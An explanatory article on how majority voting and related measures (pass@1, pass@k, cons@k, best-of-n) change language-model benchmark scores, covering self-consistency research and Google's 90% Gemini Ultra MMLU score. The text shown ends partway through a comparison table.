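# Majority voting over repeated AI answers, and whether the benchmark scores it produces carry over to ordinary use

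## How one model can have several scores on the same test

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Researchers and companies compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way of marking the replies. A benchmark score is usually the share of questions the model got right. The score depends on the model, but also on how many times the tester asked each question and what the tester did with the replies.

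In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported two scores for its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The model scored 77.9% when every attempt counted separately, and 86.7% when DeepSeek had it attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer as final. Several companies have put voted scores like the second in their launch charts for new models, although most people type a question once and read a single reply.

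Does voting improve a model's answers, and does a score obtained by voting reflect what someone who asks once can expect? These questions may have different answers.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A sample is one complete answer from a model, including any reasoning it writes out. A second sample for the same question may differ in wording, method or conclusion. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace this to how models generate text. A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Software turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random in proportion to them. It adds that token to the text, and the model uses the longer text to compute the next set of scores. One unlucky draw early in a calculation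 can therefore change everything after it.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the top-scoring token. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a lower temperature increases the differences between tokens. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal with four candidate tokens, the leading token has an 87% chance of being chosen at temperature 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2. At temperature zero the software normally just takes the top token. Answers may still differ between runs, because details of how a provider runs the model, such as which requests it processes together, can shift the scores slightly. DeepSeek tested at 0.6 because it found that always taking the top token made models with long reasoning repeat themselves more. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives the same figure as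 its usual setting for reasoning models in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

A sample can run to thousands of words, so the marking program has to extract a short answer to compare with the answer key. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out that this is trivial on a multiple-choice test, where the answer is one letter. For mathematics, DeepSeek had the model put its final answer in a box, where a simple rule can find it. Artificial Analysis extracts answers by text pattern on some tests, and on others has a second language model judge whether the reply and the key mean the same thing. For code, the tester can run the model's program to see whether it works.

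Voting also requires a way to tell when two samples give the same answer. This is easy with multiple-choice letters and whole numbers, and takes a little work with "0.5" and "one half". Two complaint letters, or two pieces of advice about a sore knee, will hardly ever match word for word, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for one version to win the vote.

Testers make smaller choices too, even on a benchmark with a format as simple as GPQA-Diamond's, a set of hard science questions with four options each. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that the tester still has to choose the wording of the instructions and the temperature, and that popular testing packages don't all use the same ones. The full set of rules for a test run, including the number of samples and how the tester arrives at the graded answer, is called the evaluation protocol.

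### Averaging steadies the score

The simplest measure is pass@1, the share of questions that a model answers correctly with a single sample. One run through a test estimates pass@1, and on a short test the estimate can be very rough. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists repeated runs of the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the 30 AIME problems of 2024. The first run scored 63.3% (19 problems right) and the second scored 80.0% (24 right). The running average was 71.0% after 16 runs and 71.8% after 64.

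For this reason many testers ask every question several times, mark each sample separately and report the average. DeepSeek used 64 samples per question on AIME and computed

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₆₄) / 64,

where each p is 1 for a correct sample and 0 for a wrong one. The number 64 is easy to misread here. Weighing a parcel 64 times gives a better idea of its weight and leaves the parcel as heavy as it was. Someone who puts one of those AIME problems to the distilled model once still has, on average, about a 72% chance of a correct answer.

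Scores on longer tests vary less between runs, but still enough to matter. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects. The pass@1 estimate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they picked, and the variation persisted at temperature zero. A published improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

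### Voting changes what the tester is measuring

*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) describes the voting procedure. The system generates several answers to one question, counts how often each occurs and returns the most frequent, breaking ties arbitrarily. Despite the name "majority voting", the winner needs only more votes than any other answer, so 30 out of 100 can be enough. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2022 under the name self-consistency, sampling several chains of reasoning and choosing the most common final answer. The resulting score, cons@k or maj@k, is the share of questions for which the winning answer among k samples is correct. Cons@64 therefore depends only on whether the winning answer to each question is correct, whereas an average over 64 samples counts the correctness of all 64 answers.

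A model plus the program that collects and counts its answers is a compound system. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) use the term for any system that tackles a task with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to a model, a search engine or other tools. In their hypothetical example, the best model solves 30% of coding-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%. A system that draws many samples from the existing model and tests each one might reach 80%, but a user who has only the model would still get 30%.

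Some companies now state the distinction explicitly. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash uses "single attempt" to exclude majority voting and parallel computing, though Google still averages several trials on the smaller benchmarks to reduce variance. The label pass@1, however, does not guarantee that each answer came from a single sample. On an earlier Gemini page, Google DeepMind described all its Gemini scores as pass@1 in a note that also defined a "multiple attempts" setting, in which the system may choose among candidate answers. Such a system still submits one answer, but selects it from several samples.

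### Counting any success, and picking the best

Pass@k treats a question as solved if at least one of k samples is correct, whether or not anyone could tell which. The standard estimate comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The tester generates n samples per problem (they used 200), counts the c correct ones and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

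where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. The tester then averages over the problems. The measure climbs quickly: *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the case of a model that is right in a quarter of its samples, for which pass@10 is already about 94%.

It makes sense to measure that when something outside the model can check the answers, such as a set of tests that a program has to pass. A student with ten different answers to a homework problem and no answer key is much worse off than you would expect from the 94%.

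In best-of-n, the practical counterpart of pass@k, the system generates n samples and keeps the one that a scoring model or a test rates highest, so the result depends heavily on the scorer. The 2021 paper reports results for Codex-S, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 short programming problems. A single sample per problem solved 37.7% of them. Generating 100 samples per problem and keeping the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token solved 44.5%. Using the benchmark's own tests to choose among the samples solved 77.5%, which is the pass@100 score. For a third of the problems, the probability rule picked a broken program even though a working one was among the samples. In related experiments, ranking samples by total probability, without averaging over their length, sometimes did slightly worse than picking at random.

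Extra attempts can raise a system's score on all these measures. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a measure that usually falls with more attempts. This measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. An agent that completes a task 75% of the time succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time, which matters to a customer who relies on it every day.

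### One question with four possible answers

Suppose a model answers a question with A 40% of the time, B 25%, C 20% and D 15%, and that the samples are independent. The table gives its chance of success under each measure, first if A is the correct answer and then if B is. Ties in a vote are broken at random.

| Measure | A is correct | B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 40% | 25% |
| cons@3 | 45% | 24% |
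| cons@64 | about 92% | about 6% |
| Vote among thousands of samples | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| pass@64 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A vote over three samples barely changes anything. With 64 samples, answer A gets about 26 votes on average and answer B about 16, and B only occasionally comes out ahead by luck. With thousands of samples, it almost never does. The vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not it is correct. Chen and colleagues give the general form in their paper on voting. With unlimited samples, the vote is right when the correct answer is the single most likely one, and wrong when some incorrect answer is more likely.

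If B is correct, pass@64 will almost certainly count the question as solved, even though B loses nearly every vote. The chance that all 64 samples miss B is 0.75 to the power of 64, or about one in a hundred million. The best-of-64 score could be almost anything, depending on the scorer used to choose among the samples. It would equal pass@64 with a perfect scorer and pass@1 with one that picks at random.

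Suppose the model's answers split this way on every question of a test, with the favourite correct on half the questions and the runner-up correct on the other half. Its pass@1 is 32.5%, a very large vote scores 50%, and pass@64 is close to 100%. All three figures are correct, but only the 32.5% describes what a person gets by asking once. Voting raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to near certainty on half the questions but lowers it from 25% to almost nothing on the other half, a loss that the 50% score doesn't show.

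### Longer attempts and more attempts

Voting is one way to use more test-time compute, which is the computing a trained model does to answer a question. The other common way is to let a single attempt run longer, so that the model writes out more reasoning steps before its final answer. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) calls the first approach parallel and the second serial. With serial compute, Anthropic found that accuracy on mathematics questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens, so each doubling of the tokens produced a similar gain. With parallel compute, the system runs several independent attempts and then selects an answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, without knowing the correct one.

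Serial reasoning makes the user wait, because each token depends on those before it. Parallel attempts can run at the same time, so the wait need not grow much, but 64 attempts of equal length take about 64 times as much computing as one. A system can also combine the two by voting over long attempts.

A long attempt is still one sample, so its score is an ordinary pass@1, and a user who can choose the same effort setting can get the same kind of answer from one request. A majority vote needs several samples and a way to count their answers. But even a pass@1 score can come from a setting that a user has to switch on. When Google compared Gemini 3.5 Flash with rivals' models, it reported the rivals' scores at their maximum reasoning settings by default, and someone who opens a chatbot and starts typing may well be using a lower setting.

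## Self-consistency, 2022: why a vote raises the score and when it lowers it

Google researchers introduced majority voting over chains of reasoning in March 2022, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). One of the largest language models of the time solved little more than half of a standard set of grade-school word problems, and voting offered a way to raise that figure without further training. The method builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains a few questions with worked solutions before the real question, and the model tends to write out its own reasoning in the same style. The usual practice was to generate a single answer by greedy decoding, taking the top-scoring token at every step.

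### Forty attempts at a word problem

Self-consistency replaces the single greedy answer with a vote. The researchers gave the model worked examples, eight for arithmetic, followed by the question. They drew 40 samples at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 so that the reasoning would vary. A program then read the final answer from each sample, ignoring the reasoning, and returned the most common one. For arithmetic, it took the first number after "The answer is", a phrase the model copied from the worked examples.

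In one of the paper's examples, a rider on a 60-mile bike trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. The greedy answer from Google's PaLM-540B was 60 − 20 = 40, which ignores the second stop. Two of the sampled chains reached the correct answer of 25 miles. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct chains of reasoning tend to end at the same answer even when they differ along the way, while mistakes lead to many different answers.

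The 2022 paper also reports a vote that gave more weight to the samples the model rated as more probable. With the probabilities adjusted for length, this vote scored 74.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, against 74.4% for a plain count. These weights hardly mattered because the model gave nearly the same probability to its good and bad solutions. Without the adjustment, the weighted vote scored 59.9%.

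### What the vote added

Wang and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results. The table gives PaLM-540B's scores on six of the tests.

| Test | One greedy answer | Vote of 40 samples | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 35.8% | 48.3% | 12.5 |
| SVAMP (varied word problems) | 79.0% | 86.6% | 7.6 |
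| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 75.3% | 81.6% | 6.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.2% | 88.7% | 3.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.0% | 80.7% | 1.7 |

The other models gained too, but by very different amounts. On GSM8K, the 20-billion-parameter UL2 went from 4.1% to 7.3%, LaMDA-137B from 17.1% to 27.7%, and the better of two GPT-3 versions from 60.1% to 78.0%. Voting can't find an answer that none of the samples contains, and on a puzzle that involved joining the last letters of four words, UL2 scored zero with or without it.

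These gains compare a vote with a greedy answer. Most people experience a slightly different pass@1, because a chatbot normally draws its tokens at random. The paper gives both figures for UL2 on AQuA, where the greedy answer scored 23.6% and a single random sample averaged 19.7%. A vote of five random samples scored 24.9%, and a vote of 40 reached 26.9%. So in this case, much of the gain from the first few votes made up for accuracy lost to random sampling.

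Wang and colleagues advised starting with five or ten samples because accuracy usually levelled off quickly, though with LaMDA it kept rising slowly up to 40. Variety among the samples also mattered. When they gave LaMDA the worked examples in 40 different orders and took a vote over the 40 greedy answers, it scored 19.2% on GSM8K, compared with 27.7% for 40 random samples from a single prompt.

### The arithmetic with two possible answers

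Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p. With an odd number of votes K, the correct answer wins if it gets at least (K + 1)/2 of them, so the chance of a correct result is

P(K) = Σ C(K, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (K + 1)/2 to K.

Each term is the chance of exactly j correct votes. If a model is right 60% of the time and votes five times, the chance of three correct votes is 34.6%, of four 25.9% and of five 7.8%, so the chance of a correct majority is 68.3%. That chance rises to about 85% with 25 votes and about 98% with 101.

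The formula is symmetrical, so voting can also lower the score. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote over five answers is right 31.7% of the time, and a vote over 25 answers about 15%. This is the arithmetic of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result showing that enlarging a jury makes its majority verdict more reliable if each juror is right more often than not, and less reliable if each is usually wrong.

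Condorcet also assumed that the jurors decide independently. Language models satisfy this very well in one sense, because the model generates each sample without seeing the others. But all 40 samples come from the same model, with the same gaps in its training, so it is like asking one doctor 40 times instead of asking 40 doctors. Repetition corrects occasional mistakes such as misreading a line, because she will probably read it correctly the next time. But if she learned the wrong dose at medical school, she will give it nearly every time.

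### More than two answers

With many possible answers, the correct one only has to be the most likely, as in the earlier example with answers A to D. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, measure its lead as

margin = (probability of the correct answer) − (probability of the most common wrong answer).

The margin can be positive even if the model is right only 30% of the time, as long as its wrong answers are spread widely. This is why the hypothesis about the bike trip matters. Voting works well on arithmetic because there are many possible wrong numbers, and mistakes at different steps usually lead to different ones.

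Li and Long call voting a "mode amplifier", the mode being the answer that the model gives most often. They also give a limit on how fast it works. If the correct answer has probability p₁, its strongest rival has p₂ and there are m different answers in all, then

chance that the vote is wrong ≤ (m − 1) · [1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²]ᴷ.

The quantity in square brackets is below 1, so the chance of an error shrinks exponentially as K grows, at a rate that depends on the gap between the two leading answers. A question on which the model splits 40% to 35% needs more than 60 times as many samples as one on which it splits 60% to 20% for the same reduction in the bound. When a wrong answer leads, a matching formula applies, and the correct answer's chance of winning shrinks exponentially.

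### Scores that rise and then fall

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) observes that many people treat voting as a safe improvement, expecting a vote over several samples to be at least as good as a single answer. By the end of 2023, Google was using a vote of 32 samples for a headline score of its Gemini Ultra model.

Chen and colleagues tested that belief in their 2024 paper. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, four sets of questions: high-school physics; GPQA-Diamond, which has hard science questions; TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model's answers are truthful; and AVeriTeC, a set of 500 factual claims to check. They put every question in multiple-choice form and collected 400 answers to each. To simulate a vote among K answers, they drew K of the 400 at random and averaged the results over 1,000 draws.

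They compared two procedures, Vote and Filter-Vote. Vote counts all the answers. In Filter-Vote, the model first rereads each of its answers, looks for problems and marks the answer correct or wrong, and only the answers marked correct are counted. If the model rejects all of them, Filter-Vote counts the full set.

On AVeriTeC, both procedures improved at first and then got worse as the number of samples grew from 2 to 1,000. On the physics questions, Vote also rose and then fell, while Filter-Vote fell and then rose. Chen and colleagues split the questions into easy ones, on which the correct answer was the model's most likely answer, and difficult ones, on which it wasn't. More samples steadily improved results on the easy questions and worsened them on the difficult ones. In one easy AVeriTeC example, a single sample was correct 67% of the time, so a large vote is practically always right.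 In a difficult one, the model gave the correct answer 34% of the time and one wrong answer 56% of the time, so asking once works about a third of the time, but a large vote is almost never right.

Filter-Vote has the same problem despite its checking stage. It picks the most common answer among those that pass the check, and the same model does the checking. If the model makes a mistake most of the time and then usually approves that mistake, the filter does little to help.

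### Why the curve turns

Voting raises the score on easy questions and lowers it on hard ones. A mixture of the two can give a curve with a peak, rather than a steady rise or fall, because the gains and losses arrive at different speeds.

Go back to questions with two possible answers, and suppose a vote of K samples (K odd) becomes a vote of K + 2. The two extra votes can change the winner only if the first K were as close as possible, with one answer ahead by a single vote. If the correct answer was one behind, two correct votes rescue it. If it was one ahead, two wrong votes sink it. Subtracting the chance of the second event from the chance of the first gives

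change in accuracy = C(K, (K+1)/2) · [p(1 − p)]^((K+1)/2) · (2p − 1).

This is positive if p is above one half and negative if p is below it. It is tiny when p is near 0 or 1, because p(1 − p) is then small and close votes are rare.

Now take a test in which a share a of the questions is easy, with success rate p₁ above one half, and the rest are hard, with success rate p₂ below one half. The two extra votes raise the overall score only if the gain on the easy questions outweighs the loss on the hard ones. After some rearranging, the condition is

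[a/(1 − a)] · [(2p₁ − 1)/(1 − 2p₂)] > [p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]^((K+1)/2).

The left side does not change with the number of votes. If p₂ is closer to one half than p₁ is, the right side grows with K and eventually exceeds the left side.

Suppose 90% of the questions are easy, with p₁ = 0.9, and the remaining 10% have p₂ = 0.4. The left side is 9 × 4 = 36. The right side is 2.7 for the step from one vote to three, 7.1 for the step to five, 19.0 to seven and 50.6 to nine. It first exceeds 36 at the step to nine, so the score should peak at seven votes.

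| Votes | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 92.4% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 92.7% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 26.7% | 92.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |

Beyond seven votes, accuracy on the easy questions can barely rise, but accuracy on the hard ones can still fall a long way. Even an unlimited vote beats a single sample here, by 90% to 85%. A tester who looked only at the overall score would be happy with seven votes, but a user with one of the hard questions would have been more likely to get the right answer by asking once.

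The score can also fall first and then rise. Chen and colleagues simulated a test with 40% easy questions at p₁ = 0.85 and the rest at p₂ = 0.1. The score starts at 40%, drops to a little over 39% with three votes and then climbs back towards 40%. Accuracy on the hard questions starts low and falls almost to zero within a few votes, while accuracy on the easy questions takes longer to finish rising.

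Setting the two sides of the condition equal gives the best number of votes, up to rounding:

K* = 2 · log{[a/(1 − a)] · [(2p₁ − 1)/(1 − 2p₂)]} / log{p₂(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₁)]}.

For the example in the table, K* is 7.3. Chen and colleagues checked the formula on 15 simulated mixtures in which the best number ranged from 1 to 30, and it matched the simulation every time. Real questions don't fall into just two levels of difficulty, though, and estimating the levels requires a sample of questions with known answers.

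### Correct answers that lose the vote

Drawing more samples also makes it more likely that at least one of them is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 128 problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark generally harder than GSM8K. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest improvement from majority voting or a scoring model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. At 10,000 samples, the system still returned a wrong final answer on more than half of the problems even though the samples included a correct one.

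Some of those correct answers were probably luck, because pass@k on MATH checks only the final answer. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that gets 0.27% of the problems right with one sample, reached 57% with 10,000. It probably didn't work out most of those solutions, since many of the answers are small whole numbers that could easily turn up among 10,000 guesses.

Extra samples help much more when a program can check the work. On the software repair tasks of SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues raised the share of solved tasks from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, using the projects' own tests to recognise a working repair. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

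Li and Long drew nine samples for each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, to count how often a correct answer loses the vote. A wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of the problems for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and on 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. For both models, the correct answer appeared at least once but lost on 6.6% of all problems. In the other failures, about a fifth of all problems, none of the nine samples was correct. Li and Long limited each sample to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some longer solutions short, so a higher limit would probably reduce both kinds of failure.

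### Why the last few errors take so many votes

Measured scores tend to level off slowly as votes are added, which is surprising if the error on each question shrinks exponentially. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, attribute this to questions on which the top two answers are nearly tied. They call a model aligned to a question if the correct answer is its most likely one. On an aligned question, the error after x votes falls roughly as e^(−mx), where m = (√p₁ − √p₂)² measures the lead of the correct answer, with probability p₁, over its closest rival, with probability p₂.

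A test contains many questions, each with its own m, so the error on the whole test is the average of these exponential curves. Questions with a clear lead contribute little error after a few votes, so the remaining error comes increasingly from questions on which the correct answer barely leads. Feng and colleagues show that for a broad family of tests, questions with small leads are common enough that the average error falls as 1/√x. Halving the remaining error then takes four times as many samples.

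That law covers only the errors that voting can eventually fix. On questions that Feng and colleagues call misaligned, the vote converges on a wrong answer. In their experiments, the total error on questions with free numerical answers fell fairly smoothly as votes were added. Votes may be less trustworthy on multiple-choice questions, where the error often fell and then rose again, as it had for Chen and colleagues. Feng and colleagues suspect that this happens because the short list of options forces wrong answers that would otherwise scatter to concentrate on two or three letters.

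Several versions of the method use fewer samples by stopping once one answer has a clear lead. They find the same winner, so they have the same weakness, and *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) lists confident errors among the limitations of its own version.

### The vote on newer models

The 2022 gains came from models that made many careless mistakes. Newer models make fewer, at least on the older tests, and most of the measured gains have shrunk. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two Google models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 samples on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. Flash-Lite's score on MATH-500 dipped slightly beyond 15 samples, which Loo takes as evidence that extra samples can do harm. The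 evidence is weak because Loo tested Flash-Lite on only 250 questions and used a second model to pick the consensus answer instead of counting votes. The second model could have made its own mistakes.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger test, which put 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test to leading models five times each. Voting raised Claude Opus 4 from 97.1% to 98.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.6% to 98.6% and DeepSeek-R1 from 97.1% to 97.8%. For GPT-5, it corrected 18 answers and changed no correct answers to wrong ones. When a model got a question wrong, it typically chose the same wrong option all five times, so voting couldn't correct it. As models improve, careless errors seem to disappear first, leaving a larger share of errors that repetition can't fix.

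*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) reports much bigger swings. Mehta ran four models on 100 GSM8K problems with one, five and 20 samples.

| Model | 1 sample | Vote of 5 | Vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% |

Mehta's figures don't really support the conclusions that voting helps some models and harms others and that Claude Opus 4.5 overthinks easy problems. Of the eight comparisons between voting and a single sample, only GPT-5.2's gain at five votes is statistically significant by the usual test, and one such result in eight could easily be luck. Claude's fall is well within the range of chance. Its score of 74.3% is also impossible on 100 problems, which suggests that some of them weren't counted.

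GPT-5.2's single-sample score of 78% on GSM8K is strangely low. PaLM scored 74.4% with voting on the same grade-school problems in 2022, and Li and Long got an error rate of just 3.9% from GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model than GPT-5.2, with a vote of five. The low score probably reflects something in Mehta's set-up, which limited samples to 1,024 tokens and used a program that took the last number in the reply when it found no clearly marked answer. If the program sometimes picked up the wrong number, part of GPT-5.2's 12-point gain may come from the vote correcting the program's errors instead of the model's.

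Mehta also counted how many problems the vote fixed and how many it broke. With 20 samples, the vote fixed 18 of the 22 problems GPT-5.2 had first got wrong and broke 10 of the 78 it had got right. For Claude, it fixed 14 of 22 and broke 18 of 78. Reporting both counts is useful because a net change of a few points can hide many fixes and breaks. But Mehta sorted the problems into easy and hard by the result of one sample. A problem that a model solves a third of the time is therefore classed as easy if that sample happens to be correct, and when the vote gets it wrong, the vote appears to have broken something the model could do reliably.

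### One hard question, five matching answers

A person with a single hard question can copy the method by hand, by asking it in five separate chats and comparing the replies. If all five match, that is some evidence that the answer is correct. Wang and colleagues found that on GSM8K, the larger the share of samples that agreed on the most common answer, the more often that answer was correct. They suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure.

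On harder questions, high agreement among samples can be a poor sign that the answer is correct. Bahuguna drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond from two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the winning answer was correct only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Random guessing among four options gets 25%. Llama did worse on these questions than on those where its samples agreed least, and Bahuguna has no explanation for that.

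The same experiment shows how a higher average can hide losses on individual questions. Voting raised Qwen's overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%, yet it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The average still rose because most of the losses were small. A question that a model gets right 10% of the time can lose at most 10 points, while one it gets right 40% of the time can gain up to 60 if the wrong answers are scattered. The largest gains were 66 points for one model and 70 for the other. Bahuguna also tried stopping at eight samples when at least three-quarters of them agreed and drawing the full 64 otherwise. This saved samples but left accuracy practically unchanged. The two models are small and far weaker than current chatbots, so the percentages won't carry over, but current chatbots may also face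 questions hard enough that their most common answer is often wrong.

The model's probabilities did not help in choosing between sampled answers to the same question. Even when one of Qwen's samples disagreed with the winning answer, the model typically gave that sample's letter odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next-best letter. By the time a model writes the letter, it has already written a page of reasoning that leads to it, so the odds mostly reflect how well the letter fits that reasoning.

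Five matching answers can be only slightly more reliable than one. Suppose a person asks two kinds of questions and can't tell them apart. On 70% of them the model is right nine times out of ten, and on the other 30% it makes the same mistake nine times out of ten. A single answer is correct 66% of the time. Five matching answers occur on about 59% of the questions of either kind, since 0.9 to the power of five is 0.59. They are almost always correct on the first kind and almost always wrong on the second. So when all five match, the chance that they are correct is 70%, four points higher than for a single answer. More samples wouldn't raise it.

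If the model's mistakes vary from one reply to the next, as they often do in arithmetic, five matching answers are much stronger evidence, because five separate mistakes would rarely produce the same number. The person asking usually can't tell whether its mistakes vary or repeat. Disagreement is easier to interpret. If five replies give three different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least two of those answers are wrong, and it is worth checking before relying on any of them. When the replies all agree, finding a shared mistake requires a check other than another sample, such as putting the result back into the original problem or looking it up in a source the model didn't write.

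## Gemini Ultra, 2023: the 90% score on MMLU

On 6 December 2023, Google announced Gemini, a family of models in three sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, wrote that Ultra, the largest, had scored 90.0% on a broad knowledge test called MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. They said a "new benchmark approach" let the model think more carefully before answering difficult questions. The technical report by Google's Gemini Team, *Gemini* (2023), describes this approach as a vote among 32 samples, with a special rule for questions on which the samples disagreed.

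### The test and the human score

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Students collected them from free online sources, and many come from practice material for real exams. One question describes a man with low calcium after thyroid surgery and asks which damaged blood vessel would explain it.

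In the standard 5-shot format, the prompt contains five example questions with their answer letters, followed by the real question. The model writes no reasoning, and its answer is whichever of the four letters it rates most probable. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% this way in 2020. By the time of Google's announcement, the best published score was 86.4%, from OpenAI's GPT-4.

The human-expert figure of 89.8% is an estimate, as no group of experts sat the test. Hendrycks and colleagues based it on 95th-percentile scores from the exams behind the questions, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exam. Where they had no such data, they made "an educated guess". Ultra's unrounded score of 90.04% is 0.24 points above their estimate, or about 34 of the 14,079 questions in the main test set. The estimate could easily be off by more than that.

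### What happened when the samples disagreed

Google called its method uncertainty-routed chain of thought. For each question, the system works as follows:

1. The model answers the question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. A program counts the answers and works out what share of the samples chose the most common one.
3. If that share is above a set threshold, the system returns the most common answer.
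4. Otherwise it ignores all 32 samples and returns the model's greedy answer, which is the option the model rates as most probable without writing any reasoning.

Suppose the threshold is 60%. If 24 of the 32 samples choose C, the share is 75% and the system returns C. If 13 choose C, 10 choose A, 6 choose B and 3 choose D, the leading share is 41%. C would win a plain majority vote, but the system returns the greedy answer instead, which might be A.

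Google chose the threshold separately for each model, using the 1,540 MMLU questions set aside for such tuning. A threshold of zero would make the method a plain majority vote, and one above 100% would make it a single greedy answer, so the best threshold can't do worse than either on the tuning questions. Tuning one number on separate questions is normal practice and probably didn't inflate the score much. But tuning requires similar questions with known answers, which someone asking a chatbot about a tenancy agreement doesn't have.

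According to *Gemini*, the rule is needed because written reasoning may do worse than a direct answer when the samples are clearly inconsistent. Ultra scored 84.0% with the greedy answer, 85.0% with a plain vote over 32 samples and 90.0% with the routed method.

These three scores show where the vote helped and where it hurt. The routed method returns the plain vote's answer above the threshold and the greedy answer below it. Its five-point lead over the plain vote must therefore come from questions below the threshold, and its six-point lead over the greedy method must come from questions above it. Compared with the greedy method, the plain vote thus gained six points above the threshold and lost five below it, so it gained only one point overall. On the main test set, that would be a net gain of about 840 questions above the threshold and a net loss of about 700 below it.

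A loss of that size is surprising. If a quarter of the questions fell below the threshold, the greedy answer would have to be right 20 percentage points more often than the vote on those questions. Perhaps written reasoning often led Ultra away from a correct answer it would have given directly. An outside test of the smaller Gemini Pro gives this idea some support. The Decoder reported that, in tests by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Pro scored 64.1% on MMLU with direct answers and 60.6% with written reasoning. But Google's filters blocked some of Pro's answers, and the researchers counted those as wrong, so the filters may account for part of the difference.

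The announcement was therefore slightly misleading about how the method worked. Pichai and Hassabis contrasted careful thinking on difficult questions with the model's "first impression". Reasoning did improve on that first impression, but only on questions where the samples mostly agreed. When the samples disagreed, probably on the harder questions, the system went back to the first impression.

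### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

The technical report gives scores for Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 under four sets of rules. It doesn't give a separate score for GPT-4 with a plain vote, but it notes that the vote alone produced all of the routed method's gain.

| How the system answered | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 points |
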